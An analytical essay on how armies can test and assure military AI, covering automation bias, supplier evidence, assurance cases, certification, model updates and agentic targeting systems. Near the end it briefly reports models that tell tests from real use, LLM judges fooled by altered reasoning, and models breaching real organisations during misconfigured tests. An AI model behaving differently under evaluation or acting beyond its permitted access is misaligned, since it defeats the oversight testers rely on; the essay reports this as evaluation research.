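Giving operators more control helps only if they know how to use it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at monitoring a machine for long periods, and that Patriot crews needed more expertise than their training gave them.

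Teaching crews to distrust computers would not solve the problem, because crews can misreport what a computer correctly shows. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to the Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

### Experiments on automation bias

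Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues measured it in students who watched gauges during a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of the events they had to respond to. Those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events that it missed. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they resisted it only about 35 per cent of the time. These results make the operator who catches 40 per cent of the drone's mistakes quite plausible, although the students were not soldiers and faced no danger.

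Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a more military task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them was marked and decide whether to attack it. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. The robot disagreed at random, but participants changed their answer to match in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

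Giving way to random advice does so much harm because people abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. If someone who is right 70 per cent of the time changes their answer in 60 per cent of disagreements, whether or not they were right at first, they will end up right in only 46 per cent of those disagreements. The experiment was a harsh test, since no army would knowingly use an adviser that guesses, and people who have only glimpsed a picture have good reason to doubt themselves. But an operator who sees a vehicle for two seconds through drizzle has similar reason for doubt.

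Some people are more prone to automation bias than others. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with greater experience. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an operator more trusting than no introduction, but Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

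None of these experiments can supply the catch rate for the brigade's operators, so the evaluator has to measure it. One method is to put known mistakes into the video that operators see during an exercise and count how many they catch. If they catch 36 out of 40, the measured rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from 76 to 97 per cent. With a drone that mislabels 5 per cent of vehicles, the operators could therefore miss mistakes on about 0.1 to 1.2 per cent of all vehicles.

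The planted mistakes should also be about as common as real ones, because operators who see a mistake every minute will become suspicious of everything. At a rate of 5 per cent, planting 40 mistakes takes 800 vehicles, or two days of flying.

### What remains to test

How much testing these methods save depends on the function. The table compares four functions, the first three from the drone and the last from a decision aid.

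| Function | Formal proof | Runtime limit | Human supervision | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the ground | Useful for a small controller and a model of the aircraft | Strong if position and map are correct | Often too slow | Sensors, map, takeover and hand-back |
| Staying inside a set area | Useful for the software that enforces the boundary | Strong if position is correct | Useful if there is time | Jamming, wind and errors near the boundary |
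| Identifying vehicles | Covers only small changes to known pictures | Weak | Varies with the operator and the conditions | The classifier, the operator and the two together |
| Proposing a battle plan | Can check fixed rules, such as fuel limits | Can block listed actions | Useful if staff have time to check the plan | The quality of the plans and of the staff's checks |

For the first two functions, the evaluator can replace a search through millions of situations with a much shorter list of checks, because position, speed and height vary smoothly and engineers can predict from physics how an aircraft will respond. Testers still need to try jamming, old maps and awkward hand-backs, but they can describe most of these problems before the first flight.

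Identifying vehicles takes nearly as much testing as before. A proof might let the team skip tests of tiny changes in brightness, and a boundary reduces the number of places it has to sample. The team still has to fly the drone past hundreds of vehicles in each kind of weather, then run more trials to measure how often the operator corrects it. Relying on a proven boundary and a well-tested ground monitor can save the brigade many flights, and it should use most of those to fly the drone past buses.

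## Developer testing, assurance cases and certification as substitutes

Even after engineers have done all they can with proofs and boundaries, somebody still has to fly the road-searching drone past hundreds of vehicles. An army short of testers might ask whether its own people have to do this. The manufacturer has already flown the drone, a consultant could write up the evidence, or the army could rely on a certificate, as airlines do when they buy aircraft. In each case the army would be relying on somebody else's judgement or on a document.

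### The supplier's own results

Developers can usually test more, and faster, than anyone else, because they know the model best and hold all its records. If a drone mistakes horse trailers for rocket launchers, they can retrain its model overnight and fly it again in the morning, while an outside team might need a month to get security clearances.

Some of a supplier's results deserve more trust than others. A buyer can check battery life in an afternoon, so a supplier gains little by exaggerating it. A report of a serious weakness is also more informative than a report of none. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a drone is good enough, and that suppliers report a serious weakness in 2 per cent of good drones and 40 per cent of bad ones. The chance that the drone is good rises only to 62 per cent if the supplier reports no serious weakness, but falls to about 5 per cent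 if it reports one.

*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the British trade body techUK, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Pentagon that current systems were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the US government disagreed. Neither side had independent test results to settle the matter. A company's criticism of its own product is more believable than its praise, but the company may also have ethical or commercial reasons to keep its model out of weapons, and those reasons are not evidence about error rates.

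A buyer can also reject a model based on its developer's own figures. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, looked at published results for four commercial models under contract to the Pentagon. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she argues that the models would probably fail to meet the usual defence thresholds for critical uses.

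However good a developer's test figures are, they may not cover what the armed forces do with the model. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. A commercial developer knows its model very well but may not have clearance to see the intelligence that goes into it. In May the Pentagon increased from one to eight the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks, so it may now have eight sets of supplier results that are hard to compare.

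Once a buyer has all of a supplier's results and not just the best ones, the next step is to check a random sample against the original recordings. A small sample can be enough. If the supplier has misreported 5 per cent of the results, an auditor who checks 59 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. But the audit would not reveal that the test conditions were too narrow, for example if the supplier flew only over empty roads in Arizona.

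### A small assurance case for the drone

A supplier can hand over thousands of test results without explaining what conclusion they support. An assurance case requires someone to write that explanation down so that others can challenge it. The short example below is for the drone and uses the invented results from its flights and from the exercise in which operators had to catch planted mistakes.

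| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On open roads in dry daylight, at 100 to 200 metres, operators will approve fewer than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets | The two sub-claims |
| Sub-claim 1 | The drone flags at most 7 per cent of civilian vehicles | It flagged 5 per cent of 800 in live flights |
| Sub-claim 2 | Operators reject at least 76 per cent of the civilian vehicles that the drone flags | They caught 36 of 40 planted mistakes |
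| Open doubt | The planted mistakes may have been easier to spot than real ones | None yet |

The sub-claims combine because an operator can approve a civilian vehicle only if the drone has flagged it. The share approved is therefore the share flagged multiplied by the share of flagged vehicles that operators fail to reject. The worst ends of the two ranges give 0.07 × 0.24, or about 1.7 per cent. Each of those limits has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being too low, so the team can be roughly 95 per cent confident in the top claim.

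This multiplication is valid only if the 40 planted mistakes resemble the drone's real ones. If operators would catch only half of the real mistakes, the worst case rises to 3.5 per cent and the top claim fails. A reviewer could ask for another exercise using false alarms from actual flights, or accept a weaker claim. Most of the document's value is in its last row, which a supplier has a strong incentive to leave out.

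A reviewer could also accept the whole argument and still reject the drone. On a road with 980 civilian vehicles, 1.7 per cent is about 16, and the assurance case does not determine whether a brigade should accept that.

### A Pentagon proposal

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose that the Department of Defense organise its AI evidence into assurance cases. Most of the group worked in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Every case would make the same top claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks ...". Developers would first write the sub-claims and an assurance plan, then test and improve the system until its stakeholders accept the case, and keep the case up to date afterwards.

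Kapusta and colleagues want to combine checks that different offices now make separately. In their example, a security team looks for ordinary software weaknesses and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither notices that an enemy could make it swerve by showing its camera a specially designed patch. A single argument about the whole robot would make that gap easier to see. It could also save time, since developers would no longer have to rerun tests for each office.

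But the framework contains no limits on error rates and does not assign roles. Developers would set the protocols and criteria that others use to express confidence in the system, with guidance from their own organisation. Kapusta and colleagues require review and acceptance by "appropriate stakeholders", but a programme could follow every step without involving anyone independent. They acknowledge that the framework needs more detail before programmes can use it.

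### The Nimrod's safety case

The main warning about assurance cases comes from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft with no AI on board. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

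He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe. The pipe's basic design was as old as the aircraft, and engineers had added the refuelling system in a hurry during the Falklands War of 1982, though either might have been tolerable without the other.

The Nimrod had a safety case, an assurance case about safety, which was meant to find dangers like this one. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work on it by 2004. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and called it essentially a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they set out to document its safety instead of questioning it. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and about another 30 per cent unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not disclosed the scale of this to the Ministry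 of Defence.

The ministry had hired an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. By the usual tests of independence QinetiQ was well placed, since it had not built the Nimrod and did not work for BAE. But according to Haddon-Cave, it signed off the work without having read BAE's reports.

An experienced engineer with the drawings could have found the fault by tracing where spilled fuel would run and what it would touch. More test flights probably would not have revealed it, because Nimrods had refuelled in the air for years without this fire. A reviewer could also have refused to sign until somebody had dealt with the open hazards. When a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, that warning should have prompted people to re-examine the safety case.

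Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant people have sufficient confidence in its top claim and have accepted the case for it. The people responsible for the Nimrod would probably have said that it met this definition on the morning of the fire. Kapusta and colleagues also require grounds for that confidence, which the Nimrod's owners lacked, but somebody has to check those grounds. For the drone, that means paying a reviewer to find a second open doubt and giving the reviewer a way to report it to someone who can ground the drone.

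### Certifying how people wrote the software

Certification is less likely to become mere paperwork, because a public authority can refuse permission to fly. Civil aviation has certified software for decades without measuring how often it fails. Manufacturers mostly follow DO-178C, a process-based standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Assessors check how developers specified, wrote and tested the software.

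Engineers first sort software by the harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must check the work, though that person may work for the same company. Engineers must also trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

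Their tests must also show that each condition in a Level A decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the drone opens a parachute only if its motor has stopped, it is above 30 metres and it is outside a no-drop zone. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one where all three conditions hold, and three where a different one fails each time. A decision with ten conditions could need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

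A disciplined process does not prove that airliner software will fail less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept the process because nobody could run the tests needed to prove that rate, as Butler and Finelli calculated. Airliner software has a very good record, although the 737 MAX crashes showed that software can follow its specification and still cause an accident.

This process suits a learned classifier poorly. Nobody can write a detailed requirement for recognising a bus, and even if someone could, an engineer could not trace the network's millions of numbers to it. The parachute tests work because a programmer wrote down the three conditions, but the classifier's conditions are spread across the whole network.

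SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation (SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324) since 2019. In the drafts, training data takes over much of the role of written requirements. Developers describe the conditions of use, show that their data covers those conditions, and stop the model learning before it enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its own detailed AI proposals in November 2025. As of late 2026, no regulator appears to have accepted the joint standard as a way to certify a learned function whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

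A finished standard would give an army evidence that the developer had collected pictures of buses in the rain and kept the test pictures separate from the training pictures. Somebody would still have to judge whether those pictures resemble the brigade's road. Aviation certificates deal with danger to the aircraft and to people it might fall on, so a drone could earn one and still mark the wrong vehicles.

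### Who signs in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires every defence project that includes AI to follow the ministry's ethical principles, which include reliability and clear human responsibility. The ministry does not keep a list of acceptable systems, because it thinks acceptability depends on how people build and use a system more than on what the system does.

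Project teams rate each system's risk on a five-level scale, and the rating determines how senior the approver must be. Each of the ministry's main organisations has also nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee its use of AI. For the drone, this officer would be more independent of the project than its manager, but would still work for the army, which wants the drone.

The ministry describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. *The UK's AI Principles*, an undated guide from a military ethics project, adds that urgent requirements may need an amended approach. This flexibility is reasonable for a new technology, but it makes it hard to tell when a project has failed to meet the standard.

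In *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Di Cooke recommends that the ministry publish the minimum evidence it expects at each risk level. Until it does, one official might approve the drone after 100 flights and another might ask for 10,000. The rules establish who has to sign, which matters for informed risk acceptance, but that person still needs an evaluation on which to base the decision.

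### Hiring an evaluator

When the ministry's staff lack the skills, its rules require them to bring in outside help. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, examined who could provide it. They interviewed officials and companies between August and October 2025 and found "pockets of excellence" in defence testing in general, but described AI assurance in defence as immature. One interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem".

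Several officials objected to suppliers assessing their own products and wanted someone else to do it. But nobody certifies the evaluators, and an official who cannot judge a drone's classifier probably cannot judge a company that offers to test it either. Evaluators complained that they often could not see the training data or find out how soldiers would use a system. The study is based on only 15 interviews, and its purpose was to help the market grow, so it may overstate what outside companies can do.

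One interviewee suggested that the government set the criteria, industry test against them, and the government then validate the result itself or through a third party. This would keep most of the speed of developer testing. It would work only if the final check included some new testing, because a validator who just reads the supplier's report would repeat QinetiQ's mistake or a milder version of it.

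Who pays for the test also matters, because the drone's maker and the programme office both want the drone to pass. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment that assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, payment may not have been the main cause. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging a drone.

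The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* names Scale AI as one of the companies that help the Pentagon test models. Scale AI also leads Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning, so it sells AI to the same customer. This does not necessarily bias its tests, but the department should not let it evaluate its own products or those of its rivals. For Britain, Cooke proposes buying assurance under a separate contract from the AI system.

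### Who sets the test

Even a well-paid and honest evaluator can only report on the test it is given. Governments have started to build shared platforms so that suppliers no longer choose their own tests. In November 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence launched its AI Model Arena, where suppliers compete on how well their models handle defence tasks. According to CSIS, it tests models with varied inputs and under attack instead of on a fixed set of questions, but it was still a pilot in 2026. Karner and colleagues point out that such competitions are a poor test of AI built into a larger system. For example, the arena could rank five classifiers on the same pictures of lorries without detecting a shaking camera mount in the system that uses the winner.

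On 11 March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked industry for something similar: an "evaluation harness", or software that runs any supplier's model through the same tasks and scores the answers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, would measure models against "government-defined criteria", launch automated attacks, simulate poor communications and serve many programmes. Michael Peck writes in Military Times that officials also wanted to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Companies had until 24 March to reply. The unit does not appear to have announced a winner by late 2026.

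The government would define the criteria, but it asked vendors to propose ways of turning them into tests. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) lists the work involved, including breaking a mission into measurable tasks and deciding how to score them. Those choices can determine the result. For example, a test that counted only the lorries found, and ignored false alarms, would favour a drone that flags everything. The officials asked for a system that gives no supplier a built-in advantage, and they could enforce this by barring anyone who writes the tests from competing in them.

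A shared platform also passes its errors on to every programme that uses it. If 3 per cent of the answers in its scoring key are wrong, a perfect classifier will score 97 per cent, and a worse one that reproduces the key's errors could score higher. If twenty programmes share a faulty test, all twenty might buy a bad drone instead of just one. Somebody outside the platform therefore has to check it from time to time against live trials.

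The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian US agency, announced another platform in July. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. The agency neither sells nor fields the models, so it is a more credible examiner than a vendor. However, a civilian test is unlikely to include military cases such as lorries under camouflage nets.

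### Which methods replace independent judgement

Formal proof comes closest to replacing independent judgement, followed by simple runtime limits, though neither helps much with the classifier. Once an independent engineer has confirmed that a proof covers the right property, or that a limit works under jamming, nobody has to reassess it for each new road.

Certification authorities, outside laboratories and government test platforms are ways of organising independent evaluation, so they don't really replace it. They can save an army a lot of work if the developer neither chooses the test nor controls the examiner's pay. The remaining methods still need someone independent to judge the result. Developers' tests and assurance cases provide material for that judgement, and a human operator is part of what the evaluator has to test. The fifth premise therefore holds for any function that has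 to recognise things, and is weaker for functions that engineers can fully specify.

The drone's manufacturer could run most of the flights and hand over every result. The army would check 59 of those results against the recordings, fly the drone past 800 civilian vehicles on a road the manufacturer has never seen, and repeat the operator exercise with false alarms from those flights. At 400 vehicles a day, the army's flights would take two days.

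## Systems that change after they are tested

Two days of flying would give the army a result for one version of the drone's software. If the manufacturer releases a new version the following week, the army's report will describe software that the brigade no longer uses. Even if the evaluators were independent, chose their own road and kept their pictures secret, the commander would not know how often the new version mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

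A howitzer stays much the same for years after its trials, but developers replace learned models far more often. Some of the newest systems also keep a memory of past work or choose which databases to search. The army then has to work out how much of the earlier test evidence still applies to the system soldiers are using.

### A new model every 30 days

Hegseth's rule on adopting new models could require an army to replace a model every 30 days if a supplier released one each month. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Testers who start over with each model would need to run about 100 failure-free trials a day, and they would finish just as the next model arrived. A test plan that allows one failure would need about 158 trials a day.

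The road-searching drone passes 400 vehicles a day, so testers could finish within this schedule, in 7.5 days, and the brigade would have a tested model for the other three weeks. But ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials, or 75 days with one drone, and by then the manufacturer would have replaced the model twice. The army could shorten the testing by flying ten drones at once, but someone would still have to check every answer.

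Testers have a much harder time keeping up with changes to a tool that drafts battle plans. If experienced staff can judge five plans a day, they can judge 150 in 30 days. Even if all 150 are good, the staff can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 50.

Some updates will come faster than that. The UK Ministry of Defence expects that highly automated systems may need updates "in minutes and hours", which leaves no time for a new set of trials. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) puts the usual wait for permission to run new software on an American military network at three to six months or longer, and War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. These authorisations mostly concern security, so a model that is bad at recognising lorries could still receive one.

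Testers have doubted that they could test AI systems as fast as the systems change. In *Test Design Policies and Practices*, Beyrodt (2023) told an industry audience that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". He proposed testing the capability the developer delivers, then rerunning tests on the AI in later rounds.

An army could also refuse most updates. Freezing the model keeps the test evidence valid, but the army misses improvements while the enemy goes on adapting. That trade-off seems reasonable for a model that helps choose targets, unless the update fixes a known fault, but it is a poor one for a model that summarises meetings.

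### What old evidence is worth

Testers rarely have to repeat every test after an update. With change-impact analysis, engineers work out which parts of a system the update could affect and retest only those. If an update changes the colour of the box around a marked vehicle, the army can keep its results for the battery, the flight limits and the classifier. But it might want to repeat the operator trials, because a red box could make tired soldiers more likely to accept a false alarm.

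This method assumes that engineers can find every route by which a change spreads. They often can in ordinary software with separate parts, but retraining a network can adjust millions of numbers at once, and nobody can trace how each adjustment affects the way it classifies buses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises that tests must use the same version of the software as the reliability claim. It says that data from earlier versions of learned components are probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough. So after a retraining, the existing evidence still applies to the drone's boundary software, but most of it no longer applies to the classifier.

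Testers can check the new classifier with a regression test, rerunning stored cases to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Suppose the army keeps 1,000 pictures. The old version gets 950 right and the new one gets 960, but the new one might have corrected 40 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in four. All 30 new mistakes could also be on pictures of school buses, so an evaluator should read the list of new mistakes before looking at the score.

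A regression test works only if the stored pictures still resemble the road and the developer has not trained on them. Monthly retesting can undermine the second condition, because the developer gets twelve scores a year from the same secret pictures and could use them to tune the system to those pictures.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that treating the old version's test results as a safe minimum for the new version can make an assessor overconfident, even when the new version is certainly better. The developer's strongest argument usually relies on this seemingly cautious inference from the new version being better.

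In an invented example, an assessor thinks a drone is equally likely to be good, failing 1 time in 1,000, or bad, failing 1 time in 20. An update leaves a good drone unchanged but improves a bad one to 1 failure in 200. The updated drone then completes 100 trials without a failure. If the assessor still assumes that a bad drone fails 1 time in 20, they will be 99 per cent sure that this one is good. The correct figure is 60 per cent, because the update made a bad drone much more likely to pass all 100 trials.

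Assessors can allow for this by assuming the worst case consistent with what they know. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply this approach to a driverless car that has run safely through the winter and keeps running into the summer. In their example, 14 per cent of winter situations and 9 per cent of summer ones are hazardous, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter runs can count as only about 120 summer runs, and that additional winter runs would add less and less.

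That is little credit for the old evidence in what looks like an easy case, since the car's software stayed the same and the conditions probably improved. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Their calculation still improves on the usual practice, in which assessors either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. Courtney gives a military example of discarding it. If the Navy took an Air Force model that monitors aircraft engines and adapted it to ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

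### Agents that remember and choose

All of this assumes that somebody announces the change, which may not happen with an AI agent. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses databases, sensors or other programs to do so. It may keep notes from one task to the next that affect what it does later, so its behaviour can change every day for a month while the software version stays the same.

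Richard and colleagues examined how this affects military testing in their August 2026 study of command and control, the work of directing forces. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

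| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's inputs, actions and connections in advance | It selects sources and tools while it runs |
| Stability | A test repeated next week will examine the same system with the same goal | Its memory grows and its priorities can shift |
| Composability | Parts that work separately are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free-form text that no engineer specified |
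| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | It can work faster, and on more tasks, than a person can follow |

In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It chooses which radars and other sensors to query based on where it calculates the map has gaps. If testers put the task group in fog, the agent may query different sensors. If the map then gets worse, the testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the change of sensors caused it. The agent also carries the map over from one watch to the next, and an officer coming on duty can't tell what the sensors detected from what the agent inferred. A submarine on the map might be a sonar contact or the agent's guess from the day before. Because nobody has installed new software, nothing prompts a new test.

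In another scenario, an agent that helps plan a campaign delegates supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering to three other agents. Each can produce a plan that is sound under its own assumptions about where the troops will be and when. But the supply plan might put the fuel at a crossroads on Tuesday, while the strike plan needs it forty miles away on Monday. Testers who examine the three agents separately would pass all of them. Human staff officers might have caught the conflict by talking to each other, but the agents have replaced those conversations.

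Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a task has 20 steps, about 18 per cent of its tasks will contain at least one wrong step, assuming the steps are independent. In practice, an agent might correct an early mistake or build the rest of the plan on it, so testers have to run whole tasks many times instead of multiplying results for single steps.

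According to Richard and colleagues, changes to a system after testing undermine the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Testers can still claim that an agent's plans stay within the fuel supply, and they can still check 200 plans as evidence. But they lack a good reason to expect the agent's plans in the field, after a month of accumulated notes and with three new databases, to resemble those 200. Checking another 200 on the same range would not provide that reason.

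Testing each part of a system more carefully doesn't show how the parts will behave together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone. Testers may also be wrong about what an agent can reach. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

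A model may also behave differently in a test if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance.

Richard and colleagues did not test any agents, and they infer most of the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods. Secret programmes may have solved some of these problems already. The study also identifies supervisability as a problem but does not assess it, because doing so would take experiments with human operators and a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour. Richard and colleagues call this the largest gap, and it matters a great deal because armies that buy agents usually promise that a person will stay in charge of them.

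### The claims that survive

Richard and colleagues think testers can support narrower claims about an agent if the methods for testing those claims mature.

An agent is easier to test if it works within a bounded mission. Testers could make progress with a claim like "this agent drafts supply plans for one brigade, from these six databases, for staff to approve", whereas "this agent helps commanders" is too vague to test. Makers of driverless cars already limit their claims by road type, speed and weather. Such limits will be less reliable for a military agent, because an enemy can change the conditions of a mission much more than the weather can.

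Testers can judge the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. A supply plan may look fine even though the agent based it on last month's fuel figures. Checking every step by hand takes too long, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues report that such judges can be fooled. In one study, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judge's rate of wrongly approving failed work rose by up to 90 per cent. They think these judges are better for finding cases that deserve a closer look than for certifying a system.

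A third claim is that software blocks certain actions before the agent can take them, such as any order that commits more fuel than the brigade has. Engineers can test or even prove that the software enforces such a rule, as they can with the drone's boundary, but they cannot do this for an instruction like "follow the commander's intent".

Finally, testers can measure how much the agent's results vary. They might give it the same task 50 times, resetting its memory each time. If 45 of the plans are acceptable, the true success rate for that task is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. The army can then repeat the test with the memory the agent has after a month in service. It needs the first figure to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

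An army that accepted only these claims would have to give up much of what makes an agent attractive, such as its freedom to find new sources, or use that freedom without evidence.

### Agent Network and the targeting figures

The Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project of this kind, on 25 June 2026. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise commanders options "within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. It builds on Maven and on software from Lumbra, a company led by veterans and former intelligence professionals. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

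Officials say that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The CDAO nevertheless includes "kill chain execution" in Agent Network's scope. Both can be true if agents prepare each step towards a strike and a person approves it. In that case, commanders' control depends on supervisability, the group of assumptions that Richard and colleagues did not assess.

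It is a good sign that the department promises rigorous testing during fielding as well as development. But the announcement names no tester and sets no error rate, and Manual 5000.101 does not cover agents built on language models. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. War on the Rocks later reported that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had made no statement on their status.

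Commanders were already using language models in targeting before the launch. War on the Rocks gives no source for its figure of roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the American campaign against Iran. The other figures in the article have different origins:

| Figure | Who it comes from, according to War on the Rocks |
|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Pentagon data |
| Targeting accelerated to 5,000 in one day | Project Maven |
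| A goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour | Intelligence officials |
| 60 per cent of objects correctly identified, against 84 per cent for human analysts | Evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, as of 2024 |

The first three figures measure speed or volume, and the organisations behind them have reason to promote large numbers. The strike total doesn't show how many of the targets came from a language model. The accuracy figures measure how well Maven recognised objects at least two years ago, not how well Claude ranks targets. A language model that ranks a classifier's detections can carry over the classifier's mistakes and add its own.

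At these speeds, people may have little time to review each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. At 1,000 an hour, it is one every 3.6 seconds, so even 100 reviewers working at once would have only six minutes for each target. A reviewer with six minutes and a fluent summary is likely to show the automation bias that psychologists have measured in much calmer settings.

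### Silent running and limited release

If armies can't finish testing a system before it changes, they could collect the evidence while soldiers use the system. This is the last of the proposed substitutes for independent testing before fielding, and the most promising one for fast-changing systems.

The safest version is silent running, in which the brigade's operators keep using the old classifier while the new one processes the same video. They don't see the new classifier's results, so it can't affect their decisions. Twenty drones pass 8,000 vehicles a day, so the new classifier would process 2,995 on the real road in a morning. But checking its answers would take the whole 30 days if the brigade's analysts can establish the truth about 100 vehicles a day.

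Differential testing of the two versions would save some of that time. Silent running also leaves out the operators, who may react badly to the new version's false alarms. Silent running works less well for agents than for classifiers, because an agent changes its situation when it queries sensors and sends requests. A silent copy is not allowed to do these things, so it gets different information from the one that will later go into service.

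The next stage is limited release. Suppose an army has 100 drones and an update with a fault that causes a serious error once in every 1,000 vehicles. If all 100 drones get the update at once, they will make about 280 of these errors in the first week. If only two get it, they will make about six, with a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. If somebody notices an error, the army can stop the release before the other 98 drones get the update.

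If a fault appears once in 100,000 vehicles, the two drones have only about a 5 per cent chance of revealing it in a week. The army would probably release the update to everyone and then have about three errors a week. Limited release therefore protects an army well against common faults but poorly against rare ones.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more formal version for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Assessors cautiously estimate the chance that the cars will run without a failure for a fixed period. The operator expands the fleet only as far as that estimate allows, and each safe period supports a slightly larger expansion. An update resets at least part of the calculation, so monthly updates could keep the fleet in its early stages indefinitely.

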